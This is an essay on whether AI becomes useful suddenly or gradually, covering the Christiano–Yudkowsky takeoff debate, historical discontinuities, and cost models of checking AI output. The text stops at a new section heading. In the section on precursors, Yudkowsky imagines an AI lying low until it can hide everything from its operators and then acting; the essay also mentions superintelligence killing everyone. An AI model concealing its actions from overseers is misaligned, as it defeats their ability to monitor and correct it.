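# Whether AI Becomes Useful All at Once or Improves Gradually Along S-Curves

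## What the all-or-nothing view and the gradual view each claim

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how it becomes useful for intellectual work such as writing software, drafting legal documents and proving theorems. On the all-or-nothing view, AI is of little use until it outperforms people, and then its effect is sudden and large. On the gradual view, AI becomes useful well before it reaches human level, and its effect grows step by step, much as the effects of electricity and the internet did.

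OpenAI has held something like each position in turn. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to picture the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) as a "discontinuous moment" when toy systems would turn into world-changing ones. The company now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of ever more useful systems. A developer who expects one decisive moment can only rehearse for it, and so treats weak systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did when it held back its GPT-2 model in 2019. Developers who expect a series release each system and learn from how people use it.

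### One lemma, two predictions

Suppose a mathematician asks an AI system to prove a lemma, a smaller result needed for a larger proof. At first the system succeeds 10% of the time, but over some years its success rate rises to 50%, then 90%, then above that of a specialist in the field.

Under the all-or-nothing view, the mathematician gets almost nothing out of a system whose proofs are correct 10% or even 50% of the time. At 10%, nine proofs in ten contain a mistake, and finding a well-hidden mistake can take longer than proving the lemma unaided. At 50%, the mathematician still has to read every proof, because the good ones look just like the bad ones. The mathematician can stop reading only when the system is more reliable than the specialist, and can then give it hundreds of lemmas.

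On the gradual view, the mathematician benefits much earlier. A failed proof may contain the right first step or point to a theorem the mathematician did not know. At 50%, the system takes over the routine lemmas, where mistakes are easy to spot. By the time it overtakes the specialist, the mathematician has long since reorganized the working day around it, so passing that point changes little.

Much of this disagreement depends on how much time or money it takes to check whether an AI's output is right. A mathematician who can ask for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step, can check them with very little time or money. A 10% success rate is already useful to that mathematician, because ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of including a correct proof.

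### Four curves

"AI progress" can mean any of four quantities. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it. Usefulness is whether using the system on a task is better than doing without it, after accounting for the effort of checking its output and the harm from its mistakes. Adoption is how many people or firms use the technology, and for how much of their work. Economic effect is the change in what people and firms produce. Writers often use evidence about one of these to draw a conclusion about another, which is risky because one can rise sharply while the others barely change.

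AI's mathematical capability advanced a long way in 2026. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, online by March, the mathematician Daniel Litt rated the open problems that AI had solved so far about as hard as a middling or easy question in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean long, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers.

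Economic usefulness hardly increased. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, discussed an earlier batch of 372 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released, and knew of no direct practical implication of any of them. One result speeds up the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but by so little that he does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. He does expect practical value to follow once people understand the ideas. The results may not be very useful to mathematicians either. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, on the Riemann proof: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." He said this within days of the announcement, and mathematicians have only begun to study the proof. Still, a correct but unreadable proof is less useful to someone who wants to understand why a statement is true than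 to someone who only needs to know that it is true.

Usefulness can also jump while capability improves gradually. In *Gradually, then Suddenly* (2024), published in One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick described asking AI to extract the data behind a chart in an old PDF. GPT-4 had produced nonsense on similar tasks earlier that year. Its successor GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were almost flawless, and he then began giving such work to AI, though he still checked the results.

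AI adoption can rise quickly with little effect on output. *Lab vs. Life*, a post in the newsletter Second Thoughts, reports survey findings from August 2024 that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point. Adoption therefore looks faster when measured by the number of users than by hours of use. These figures are old for the field, but the gap between adoption and output has persisted. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, observed in September 2026 that AI wrote nearly all the code at many companies, while teams shipped software only moderately faster and the benefit to the software's users remained unclear.

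### Three claims inside the all-or-nothing view

The all-or-nothing view combines claims of very different strength. The strongest is that AI below human level is worth nothing in intellectual work. Few writers defend this claim in full, but it is fairly common in conversation. In *The Three AI Pills* (2026), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains of people who dismiss AI as worthless because it sent them to a closed shop or recommended the wrong number of pizzas. These people are generalising from single failures, and most have no theory of what happens above human level.

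The nearest thing to a worked-out version of the all-or-nothing view is *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He expects a future kind of AI that learns the way the human brain does. He thinks it will still be no real help with any significant intellectual work two years before it becomes superintelligent, or even much closer to that point. He does not extend this claim to large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which he says can "do a lot".

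The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel took a milder position in 2025. He argued that the AI systems of the time would not transform the economy if progress stopped, because it is "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor" out of them (quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*). He thought they lacked the ability to keep learning on the job. By December he wrote that models were becoming more impressive at the rate forecast by people who expected AGI soon, but more useful only at the rate forecast by people who expected it late (Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). On this account, the models' usefulness lags behind their capability, but they are far from useless.

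The capability-jump claim is that AI's abilities will leap from unimpressive to superhuman, regardless of how people use them. Byrnes, its clearest advocate, argues that language models gain ability quickly by imitating human text but are then limited by what people already know. He argues that a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would already have kept it from being useful at all. Once it got past that first barrier, nothing would be left to slow it down. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. Bringing such a program to the level of a skilled human took a great deal of work, and taking it far beyond that level took very little more. He guesses that going from unimpressive to superhuman would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, while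 the scenario *AI 2027* allows for millions.

The obvious objection is that a machine's advantages, such as speed, scale and easy copying, could make up for its other weaknesses before it reaches human level, which would make progress gradual. Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that is slow to remove, and he cannot think of one. Since nobody has built the system he describes, his argument rests on analogy, and the record of language models can neither confirm nor refute it.

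Other people expect a jump because of compounding, in which each improvement speeds up further improvement. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes their beliefs: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, the feedback will produce systems far beyond any human, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. He points out that each belief combines a direction with a speed, and a reader can accept the direction while doubting the speed. Compounding is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is useless before the jump, because AI must be somewhat useful to AI researchers before it can speed them up.

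The effect-jump claim is the most modest and has the most defenders. It holds that usefulness or economic effect can jump even if capability rises smoothly. Mollick's example is the digital camera, whose resolution improved year after year in a niche market until it roughly matched a typical Polaroid. Digital cameras then took over within a couple of years. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, gave a reason to expect something similar from AI. Firms must slowly and tediously rebuild their workflows to get value from a half-capable model. A "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company as a new employee would, requires far less rebuilding. If it arrives before firms have finished adapting to weaker models, much of the economic value comes at once. Aschenbrenner wrote only that the jump "could be somewhat discontinuous".

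The economist Noah Smith generalized the claim on his blog Noahpinion in November 2026. He wrote that a technology typically reaches a point where it is worth adopting, then raises productivity very quickly in that one area, and soon stops adding more. He cites studies of electrification and of computer-controlled machines. Many such local jumps add up to one large jump only if they happen together. If thousands of tasks cross their thresholds at different times, the whole economy grows smoothly, and Smith's account comes close to the gradual view. If they cross together, output jumps. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker matters here because a single product would suit every remote job at the same moment.

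### What the gradual view commits its holders to

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor set out the gradual view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*. They divide a technology's path into invention, the building of products, adoption by users, and slower diffusion, as organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage depends on lessons from the others, and many of those lessons come only from real use. *Lab vs. Life* quotes their example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan has since predicted that even complete automation of tasks in most office jobs would cause no discontinuity. AI would do whatever people can specify as a task, and people would still do the hard-to-define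 work in between, which would then determine the pace.

Gradual progress can be fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades, but that is a separate claim. *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who defended smooth progress against Eliezer Yudkowsky's more abrupt picture in 2021, now expects very rapid progress very soon. When OpenAI adopted the word "continuous", the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of AI, asked what the word meant in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. The question was fair because a curve can be smooth and still cross the whole range of human ability in three years.

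### The S-curve and log-odds

The usual shape for gradual progress is the S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then flattens. Its standard formula is the logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here y is the quantity measured, such as the share of lemmas a system proves correctly, and t is time. K is the ceiling where the curve flattens, k sets how steeply the curve rises, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, t0, when y is half of K. Long before t0, y is near zero because the denominator is very large, and long after t0, y is just under K because the term containing e is close to zero.

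When the ceiling is 100%, so that K = 1, there is a straight line inside the formula. Divide the chance of success by the chance of failure to get the odds, then take the natural logarithm:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = k(t − t0)

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which rises by a constant k every year. A system that proves 10% of lemmas has odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.2. At 50% the odds are even and the log-odds are 0. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are +2.2. Going from 10% to 50% is therefore as large a step as going from 50% to 90%, since each multiplies the odds by nine. The step before these two goes from 1.2% to 10%, and the step after them goes from 90% to 98.8%. If each step takes a year, the success rate rises by about 9 points, then 40, then 40, then 9, even though the underlying progress is steady.

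The Interconnects newsletter post *State of play of AI progress* forecasts progress of this shape, with many things that AI manages 1–5% of the time working 95% of the time in a few years. Going from 5% to 95% takes 5.9 units of log-odds, fewer than three of the steps above.

Log-odds also help distinguish the two claims. A capability jump would break the straight line, while an effect jump would leave it intact and appear elsewhere, such as in whether people use the system. For example, suppose a mathematician refuses any system that succeeds less than 95% of the time. If the system improves by one step a year, the mathematician ignores it for the three years it takes to go from 1.2% to 90%, then starts using it about four months later. Real data may not follow a logistic curve, and on a test with faulty questions the ceiling is below 100%.

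On the economic curve, a test associated with Christiano, which Byrnes quotes, is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Together with the other three curves it gives a set of predictions that evidence can bear on:

| Curve | All-or-nothing view | Gradual view |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: test results, in log-odds | Capability-jump claim: a long flat stretch, then a leap past human level within about two years. Effect-jump claim: a steady climb is possible | A steady climb, with no break at human level |
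| Usefulness: trials of people working with and without AI | Uselessness claim: no gain, or a loss, until AI is better than the people using it | Gains on some tasks while AI is still clearly worse than they are |
| Adoption: share of working hours | Close to zero, then most suitable work within a few years | A rise over many years as firms reorganise |
| Economic effect: growth of output | A one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it | A complete four-year doubling first, if a one-year doubling ever comes |

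## Whether a nearly-as-good AI has nearly as much effect

The doubling test in the last row of that table comes from *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published in 2018. "Takeoff" is the passage from AI having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Christiano argued that it would probably be slow:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
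2. The slightly worse AI would have almost the same effect. It would make the economy grow almost as fast and give its owners almost as much military power.
3. The world will therefore have changed enormously before the strongest AI arrives.

The argument relies on the profit motive. Christiano reasoned that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transforms the world, and made enormous profits for six months.

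Christiano's test for a "slow" takeoff is a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten). That is growth of a little under 3% a year, while a four-year doubling needs about 19%. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be faster than any recorded growth in world output.

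Whether Christiano's forecast holds depends on how fast AI output grows as well as how smoothly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model in which AI can do any work that people do, and total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, raising the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling begins, AI output is only 1/81, so the total rises from about 1 to 2 over those four years. With a little growth in human output, that is a full four-year doubling, as Christiano forecast. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 1/8. The total has then grown by only about an eighth in the previous four years, so Christiano's forecast fails even though AI output has grown smoothly.

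The historical record mostly supports Christiano's view. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It lists two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC. But one of them coincides with the beginning of agriculture, a change perhaps as great as the one Christiano expects from AI, and the data for that period are very sparse.

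### Precursors that did very little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, commented on the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then debated Christiano in a chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He accepted that a slightly worse system usually comes first, but he thought that the earlier system often makes no difference.

Yudkowsky's first example was the nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and graphite in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. An hour before the pile at the University of Chicago first sustained a chain reaction, it was almost critical but almost useless as a source of power. The outcome depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After 10,000 rounds of fission, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has almost died out, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold, even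 though the two piles are almost identical as pieces of engineering. Yudkowsky applied the comparison mainly to AI that improves AI, but he meant the pattern to be general.

He pointed out that the Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed. His example from AI was AlphaFold, a program from the lab DeepMind that predicts the shape a protein folds into. He said AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein shapes, but the original AlphaFold was not.

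Yudkowsky argued more generally that a precursor can have 95% of a later system's technology without having even 10% of its effect. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and is now worth a tenth as much, and which cryptocurrency carried a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. A small change in technology can produce a large change in capability, as with the pile, and a small change in capability can also produce a large change in behaviour or effect. Yudkowsky imagined that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators would lie low, while one able to hide everything would act.

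Christiano replied that he had no strong view about systems that share 90% of the technology. He was claiming that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the decisive one. Amazon and Bitcoin are weak counterexamples to that claim because what they shared with earlier systems was ideas, and both probably also grew because customers go where other customers already are. The nuclear pile is a better counterexample, since no earlier pile came close to its output.

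AlphaFold is a less clear example. Yudkowsky himself added that neither version had much affected the real world, because researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic. Christiano guessed that AlphaFold 2 was worth fairly little. Neither cited figures on how many biologists used either version, so the example illustrates a jump in usefulness on one scientific task but doesn't show how large it was.

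Christiano's first step still holds after these replies, since strong systems do have slightly worse predecessors. His second step holds if "slightly worse" means slightly worse at the job people want done, and if the job has no minimum standard the system must meet to be useful, but not if it means built from nearly the same parts. His conclusion also requires the two systems to be years apart, and for the Chicago pile the interval was an hour.

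He expected years because an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars has few easy gains left to find. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, leapt ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers. Yudkowsky answered that inventions often appear at the edge of a large field, where nobody has invested much. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with what people were spending on transport, and he thought the decisive AI could be a similar oddity.

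### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main example was the chimpanzee, which he estimated has at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. Alexander adds in his summary that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. If AI works the same way, developers could enlarge their systems several times with modest gains, then enlarge them once more and get one that transforms the world.

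Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, which had little to do with the ability to do science or build up technology. When a process selects for one trait, that trait tends to improve smoothly, while others can jump. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness. If a small change would make a system far more useful, they have a strong incentive to find it early and put it into weak systems first. Alexander compares chimpanzees to a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. Its sales would jump when it opened one, but few companies would forget to set one up in the first place.

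Yudkowsky agreed that the curve should look somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability. But he argued that because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, the human case still shows that a small change to an ape's brain can produce a mind that masters nuclear physics. Such changes, he held, exist whether or not anyone is looking for them. He accused Christiano of noting that the circumstances were different and then returning to the assumption that progress is smooth.

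Christiano's argument about timing is the stronger one. The human case shows that a small change can have a huge effect, but not that thousands of well-paid researchers would overlook that change until their systems were otherwise complete. It is also unclear what the change was. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, humans may owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to better individual brains. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later critique of Christiano's answer, moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Supporters of the analogy cannot use it to predict a date either. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website for Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, concedes that nobody knows where the thresholds are or how close AI is to them.

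### Rules that hold weak systems back

Another reason Yudkowsky expected little warning in the economic figures was that he thought regulation would keep imperfect AI, however capable, from having much effect. Most of the time it takes to bring out a vaccine is spent getting permission to sell it, so designing it faster hardly helps. Perfect machine translation would not change immigration law. In his view, an improvement is rewarded economically only if it is large enough to get around the rules, as Bitcoin did after an earlier digital currency, e-gold, had run into legal trouble. He therefore expected world output to stay on trend until a superintelligent AI, which would need nobody's approval, killed everyone.

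Christiano said there was room to improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He said some governments would block such work, but probably not all. He also predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal before anything drastic happened.

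Regulation could well limit the effect of weaker systems in medicine, housing and transport. It is much less likely to do so in software, and Yudkowsky himself named coding tools as a relatively unregulated business where income might leap. His argument also makes his forecast hard to test, because he predicts normal growth until the end, and someone who expects no takeoff at all would also predict normal growth.

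### How often past technologies jumped

Alexander calls this trading of comparisons "reference class tennis". One side argues that AI will be slow because the industrial revolution was slow, and the other that it will be fast because the atomic bomb was fast. Counting jumps across many technologies is a better guide. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 and was rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the invention arrived 95 years early. The investigation classed jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and jumps of more than 100 years as large.

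The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty contained a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 contained one equal to at least a hundred years. Many of these trends were so irregular that a jump meant little. Twelve of the 38, about a third, had a large jump that clearly broke the earlier pattern. Ten events caused all of these jumps, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. The researchers had picked trends that they expected to jump, so a third is an upper limit on the share of trends in general that do. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, jumped by as much as ten years.

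*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also reported more jumps for features of products, such as the size of ships, than for other quantities, with averages of 4.6 and 0.7 jumps of any size. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship and roughly 400 years ahead of the trend, but its owners never filled its holds. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but they were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power.

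AI Impacts' explanation for this favours Christiano. If a gun became a hundred times more valuable once its bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The speed of bullets would jump, but the value of a gun minus its cost would not. The explanation assumes that everyone anticipates the gain in value. Grace found no jump in any of the three metrics closest to overall value, but these were also the hardest to measure.

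The history of flight is better evidence for Yudkowsky. The Wright Flyer's top speed of 30 miles per hour was about the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic record, because they could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Steady progress in aircraft produced a large jump in transatlantic travel because an aeroplane needed enough range for the whole crossing before its speed mattered. Yudkowsky was right that the early aeroplanes did nothing for transatlantic passengers, but anyone who had plotted their range could have predicted the jump.

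Human ability might be such a pass mark for AI. An employer may pay nothing for a system slightly worse than an employee and a great deal for one slightly better, so payoffs could jump at human level even if capability improved gradually. AI Impacts considers this idea weak because people differ widely in skill and a machine's advantage varies from task to task, so there is no single level at which AI overtakes everyone. This objection has less force when an employer must choose a person or a machine for a whole job, as they would with Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker.

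### How the two forecasts had fared by late 2026

World output has not doubled in any four-year period, and AI has not visibly sped up its growth. Economic forecasters still disagree about whether it will. *Growth bet* (2026) sets out the terms of an August wager on whether American output per person will grow unusually fast. Only growth above the previous peak counts, so a rebound from a recession cannot win the bet. Yudkowsky had asked for the same protection in 2021, when Christiano proposed betting on 10% growth in a single year.

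Revenue has risen much faster. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of $30.5 billion in December 2025, according to the forecasting organisation Sage. Rough estimates since then put AI companies' revenue at about 0.4% of American output, after roughly tripling each year. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes an analyst who could find no software company that had grown as fast as OpenAI at a similar size.

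Christiano's forecast for OpenAI's coding model Codex was far too low if it is read as a forecast for coding tools in general. He guessed that its value would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Even starting from $10 million in 2021, that gives $160 million in 2025, about half of one percent of the three companies' revenue. Coding tools must have earned a much larger share, given how many firms now have AI write most of their code. But he was right that weak coding assistants would come first and improve year after year. Yudkowsky had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would surprise him, so the outcome is little evidence for or against his view.

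By a rough calculation, the revenue figures shift the odds towards the gradual view by a factor of about 2.4. Suppose that, on the abrupt view, the probability for AI revenue just before takeoff is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million to $10 trillion a year. Revenue of $30.5 billion is about three and a half of the six factors of ten up that range, so reaching it without a takeoff rules out 58% of the probability. The result depends heavily on the assumed range, and Yudkowsky had allowed for a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions.

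Yudkowsky won the one bet that he and Christiano agreed on. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano had written that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That was about right, because an event that Yudkowsky considered twice as likely as Christiano did should double the odds of a hard takeoff, which raises the probability from 30% to 46%. But the medal was evidence of fast progress more than of a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* explains that a Google model had already, in May, solved a medium-hard problem from that year's American olympiad.

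Systems that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis have had little economic effect, so Yudkowsky's scepticism looks sound here. His explanation, government rules, looks weaker. Programming is lightly regulated and AI has spread through it quickly, but the benefit to people who use the software is still unclear. Slow reorganisation inside firms fits that pattern better.

If very strong AI is close, each year of ordinary growth also makes Christiano's test harder to pass. Suppose the first one-year doubling of world output began in January 2030. To pass the test, output would have to double over the four years from 2026 to 2029. If it grew by 3% in 2026, it would need to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years.

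## When a tool that is worse than a person is worth using

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a slightly weaker AI has only a slightly weaker effect. A short calculation answers this for a single task. The model used here is an illustration and doesn't come from a published study.

A person needs time T to do a task alone. Working with an AI, the person spends time c on writing the request and checking the answer, and the AI succeeds with probability p. When it fails, the person notices and does the whole task by hand. The expected time with the AI is then c + (1 − p)T, which is shorter than T when

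p > c / T

The AI saves time if its chance of success is greater than the share of the job's time that prompting and checking take up.

If a task takes a person 60 minutes, and prompting the AI and checking its work takes 10, the AI is worth using once it succeeds more than 17% of the time. When it fails, the person does the task themselves, so the average time is 40 minutes at a 50% success rate and 16 minutes at 90%. Each extra percentage point saves another 36 seconds, so usefulness rises in a straight line, with no jump when the AI reaches human level.

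If a task takes a person an hour and prompting and checking the AI take 55 minutes, the AI has to succeed more than 92% of the time to save time on average. Summarizing a long contract is roughly like this, because finding out whether the summary omits an important clause means reading the contract. Even a perfect AI would save only five minutes if the person kept checking its work.

The time c can fall without the model becoming more capable. A proof checker shortens it for mathematics, and a better interface can shorten it for ordinary work. In One Useful Thing, Mollick compares two features that let a chatbot write and run small programs. GPT-4's version had existed for over a year and could do more, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was faster and easier to use, which Mollick thought was enough to make people adopt it.

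The rule is too strict because it assumes a failed attempt is worthless. If repairing a failed draft takes half as long as starting afresh, an AI that never gets the task fully right still cuts an hour-long task to 40 minutes, with 10 for prompting and checking and 30 for repairs.

People also gain more if they know which tasks to give the AI. Suppose c is 25 minutes, and an AI succeeds at 90% of one half of a person's tasks and 10% of the other half. Using it for every task cuts the average time from 60 minutes to 55. Using it only for the first half cuts the average to 45.5.

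### Mistakes that nobody catches

So far the person has noticed every failure. Now let a share m of the failures slip through, each at a cost L, measured in minutes of work. The expected cost of the task becomes

c + (1 − p)((1 − m)T + mL)

With c = 10, p = 0.9 and m = 0.2, the person misses one failure in five, so a mistake gets through on one task in fifty. If each missed mistake adds 600 minutes, the expected time per task is about 27 minutes, less than half the time the job takes by hand. If it adds 6,000 minutes, the expected time is about 135 minutes, more than twice the time by hand. To break even, the AI has to succeed 70% of the time in the first case and 96% in the second. With the success rate still at 90%, the AI would also save time in the second case if better checking let through fewer than about 7% of its failures.

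Checking AI output may become harder as models improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built from multi-week office projects. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would find only by combining several sources. After trying Anthropic's newest model in November 2026, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its shortcomings were no longer simple errors, which made them harder to describe.

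Suppose an upgrade halves the failure rate from 10% to 5%, but the remaining failures are subtler and the person misses half of them instead of a fifth. If each missed mistake adds 600 minutes, the expected time stays at about 27 minutes, so the upgrade saves nothing. If each adds 6,000 minutes, the expected time rises from 135 minutes to about 162. These figures are invented, and neither Mollick nor The Decoder measured how many mistakes people miss.

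### When usefulness does jump

The person with the contract has another option, which is to stop checking. Suppose the 55 minutes consist of 5 for prompting and 50 for checking. Without the check, the task costs 5 minutes plus the expected damage from mistakes, all of which now get through. If each mistake costs 6,000 minutes, and the job takes 60 minutes by hand, the expected costs are:

| AI's success rate | Checking every answer | Checking nothing | Saving from the best choice |
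|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61 minutes | 605 minutes | none |
| 95% | 58 minutes | 305 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 56 minutes | 65 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.5% | 55 minutes | 35 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99.9% | 55 minutes | 11 minutes | 49 minutes |

The AI saves almost no time at success rates up to 99%, but it saves most of the hour at 99.9%. In log-odds, going from 99% to 99.9% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 90%. If the AI started at 50% and improved by one such step a year, the person would save nothing at first or after one year, 4 minutes after two years and 47 minutes after three. This is the effect-jump claim applied to a single task, with capability improving steadily throughout.

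The jump need not come at human level, however. The calculation has assumed that a person working alone makes no errors, which flatters the person. Let the person make a costly mistake with probability q, and let a stand for the time spent on prompting. Handing over the task without checking then pays when

1 − p < q + (T − a) / L

An AI that fails more often than a person is still worth using if the difference in their error rates is no more than the time it saves divided by the time a mistake wastes. Suppose the AI saves 54 minutes per task and the person errs 1% of the time. If a mistake wastes 600 minutes, the AI can err up to 10% of the time. If a mistake wastes 6,000 minutes, the AI can err up to 1.9% of the time. The allowed difference shrinks to almost nothing only when a mistake wastes vastly more time than the work takes, and then an unchecked AI has to match the person to be worth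 using.

A tool therefore becomes useful all at once when checking its work takes nearly as long as doing the work, a missed mistake costs far more than the work, and failed attempts are hardly worth repairing. Some legal and medical work may fit that description. Most programming doesn't, because a programmer can check code by running it.

### An economic model without a threshold

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, reach a more cheerful result with a formal model of "cognitive tools", which include both computers and AI. In their model a worker improves a piece of work in rounds. Each round begins with some chance that the worker spots something to improve, an ability that the economists call opportunity judgment. The worker then chooses how much effort e to put in. The improvement succeeds with a probability P, which depends on the effort, the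 worker's skill s and the quality of the tool θ. A success is worth Δ, but the worker manages to make use of it only with probability α, called payoff judgment. The net gain from a round is

P(se; θ)αΔ − C(e; θ)

where C is the cost of the effort. The process ends the first time the worker finds nothing to improve.

By their definition, a tool never lowers the chance of success or raises the cost at any level of human effort. It also reduces the payoff from extra human effort relative to the cost of that effort. Adopting such a tool is always worthwhile, because the worker could put in the same effort as before and do at least as well for no more cost. Stronger tools are worth more, but the model has no threshold a tool must reach before it is worth using.

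Unlike the home-made rule, the definition doesn't account for the difficulty of checking an AI's answers. Time spent checking raises the cost of the work, and plausible mistakes can lower the chance of a good result. The two models agree when c is zero, since any success rate above zero is then worth having. Agrawal and colleagues' leading example is computer-aided design software, which does what the designer tells it to and, unlike a chatbot giving legal advice, seldom needs checking.

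Unlike the home-made rule, their model accounts for people trying less hard when they have a better tool. In the general version, effort falls after adoption and the chance of success may fall with it. In one worked version, where the chance of success P is the square root of se + θ and the cost equals the effort, the lower effort exactly cancels the tool's improvement. The error rate stays the same, and the worker takes the whole gain as saved effort. If people check better AI less carefully, they will miss a larger share of its mistakes for that reason too.

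The worked version also predicts that a worker with half the skill gains twice as much from the tool. Under the home-made rule, a slower worker has a larger T, so a weaker AI can still be worth using. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study of call centres in which newer and less productive staff gained most, but also one of small businesses in Kenya in which AI advice did not help the weakest firms. Beginners gain more from a correct answer but are probably worse at recognising a wrong one.

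The economists also work out when a firm should let a machine do the job alone. They assume that an automated system's judgment is fixed in advance, so it spots fewer chances to improve the work. Suppose a person finds something to improve in 90% of rounds and the machine in 81%. The person then makes nine attempts on average before running out of ideas, and the machine about four. Automation is worthwhile only if each of the machine's attempts is worth more than twice as much as each of the person's. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools may delay full automation, because they make the person more productive while the machine's judgment stays the same. That last assumption is doubtful for AI, because the same model can serve as a person's assistant and as an automated worker, so an upgrade improves both.

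### Programmers timed with and without AI

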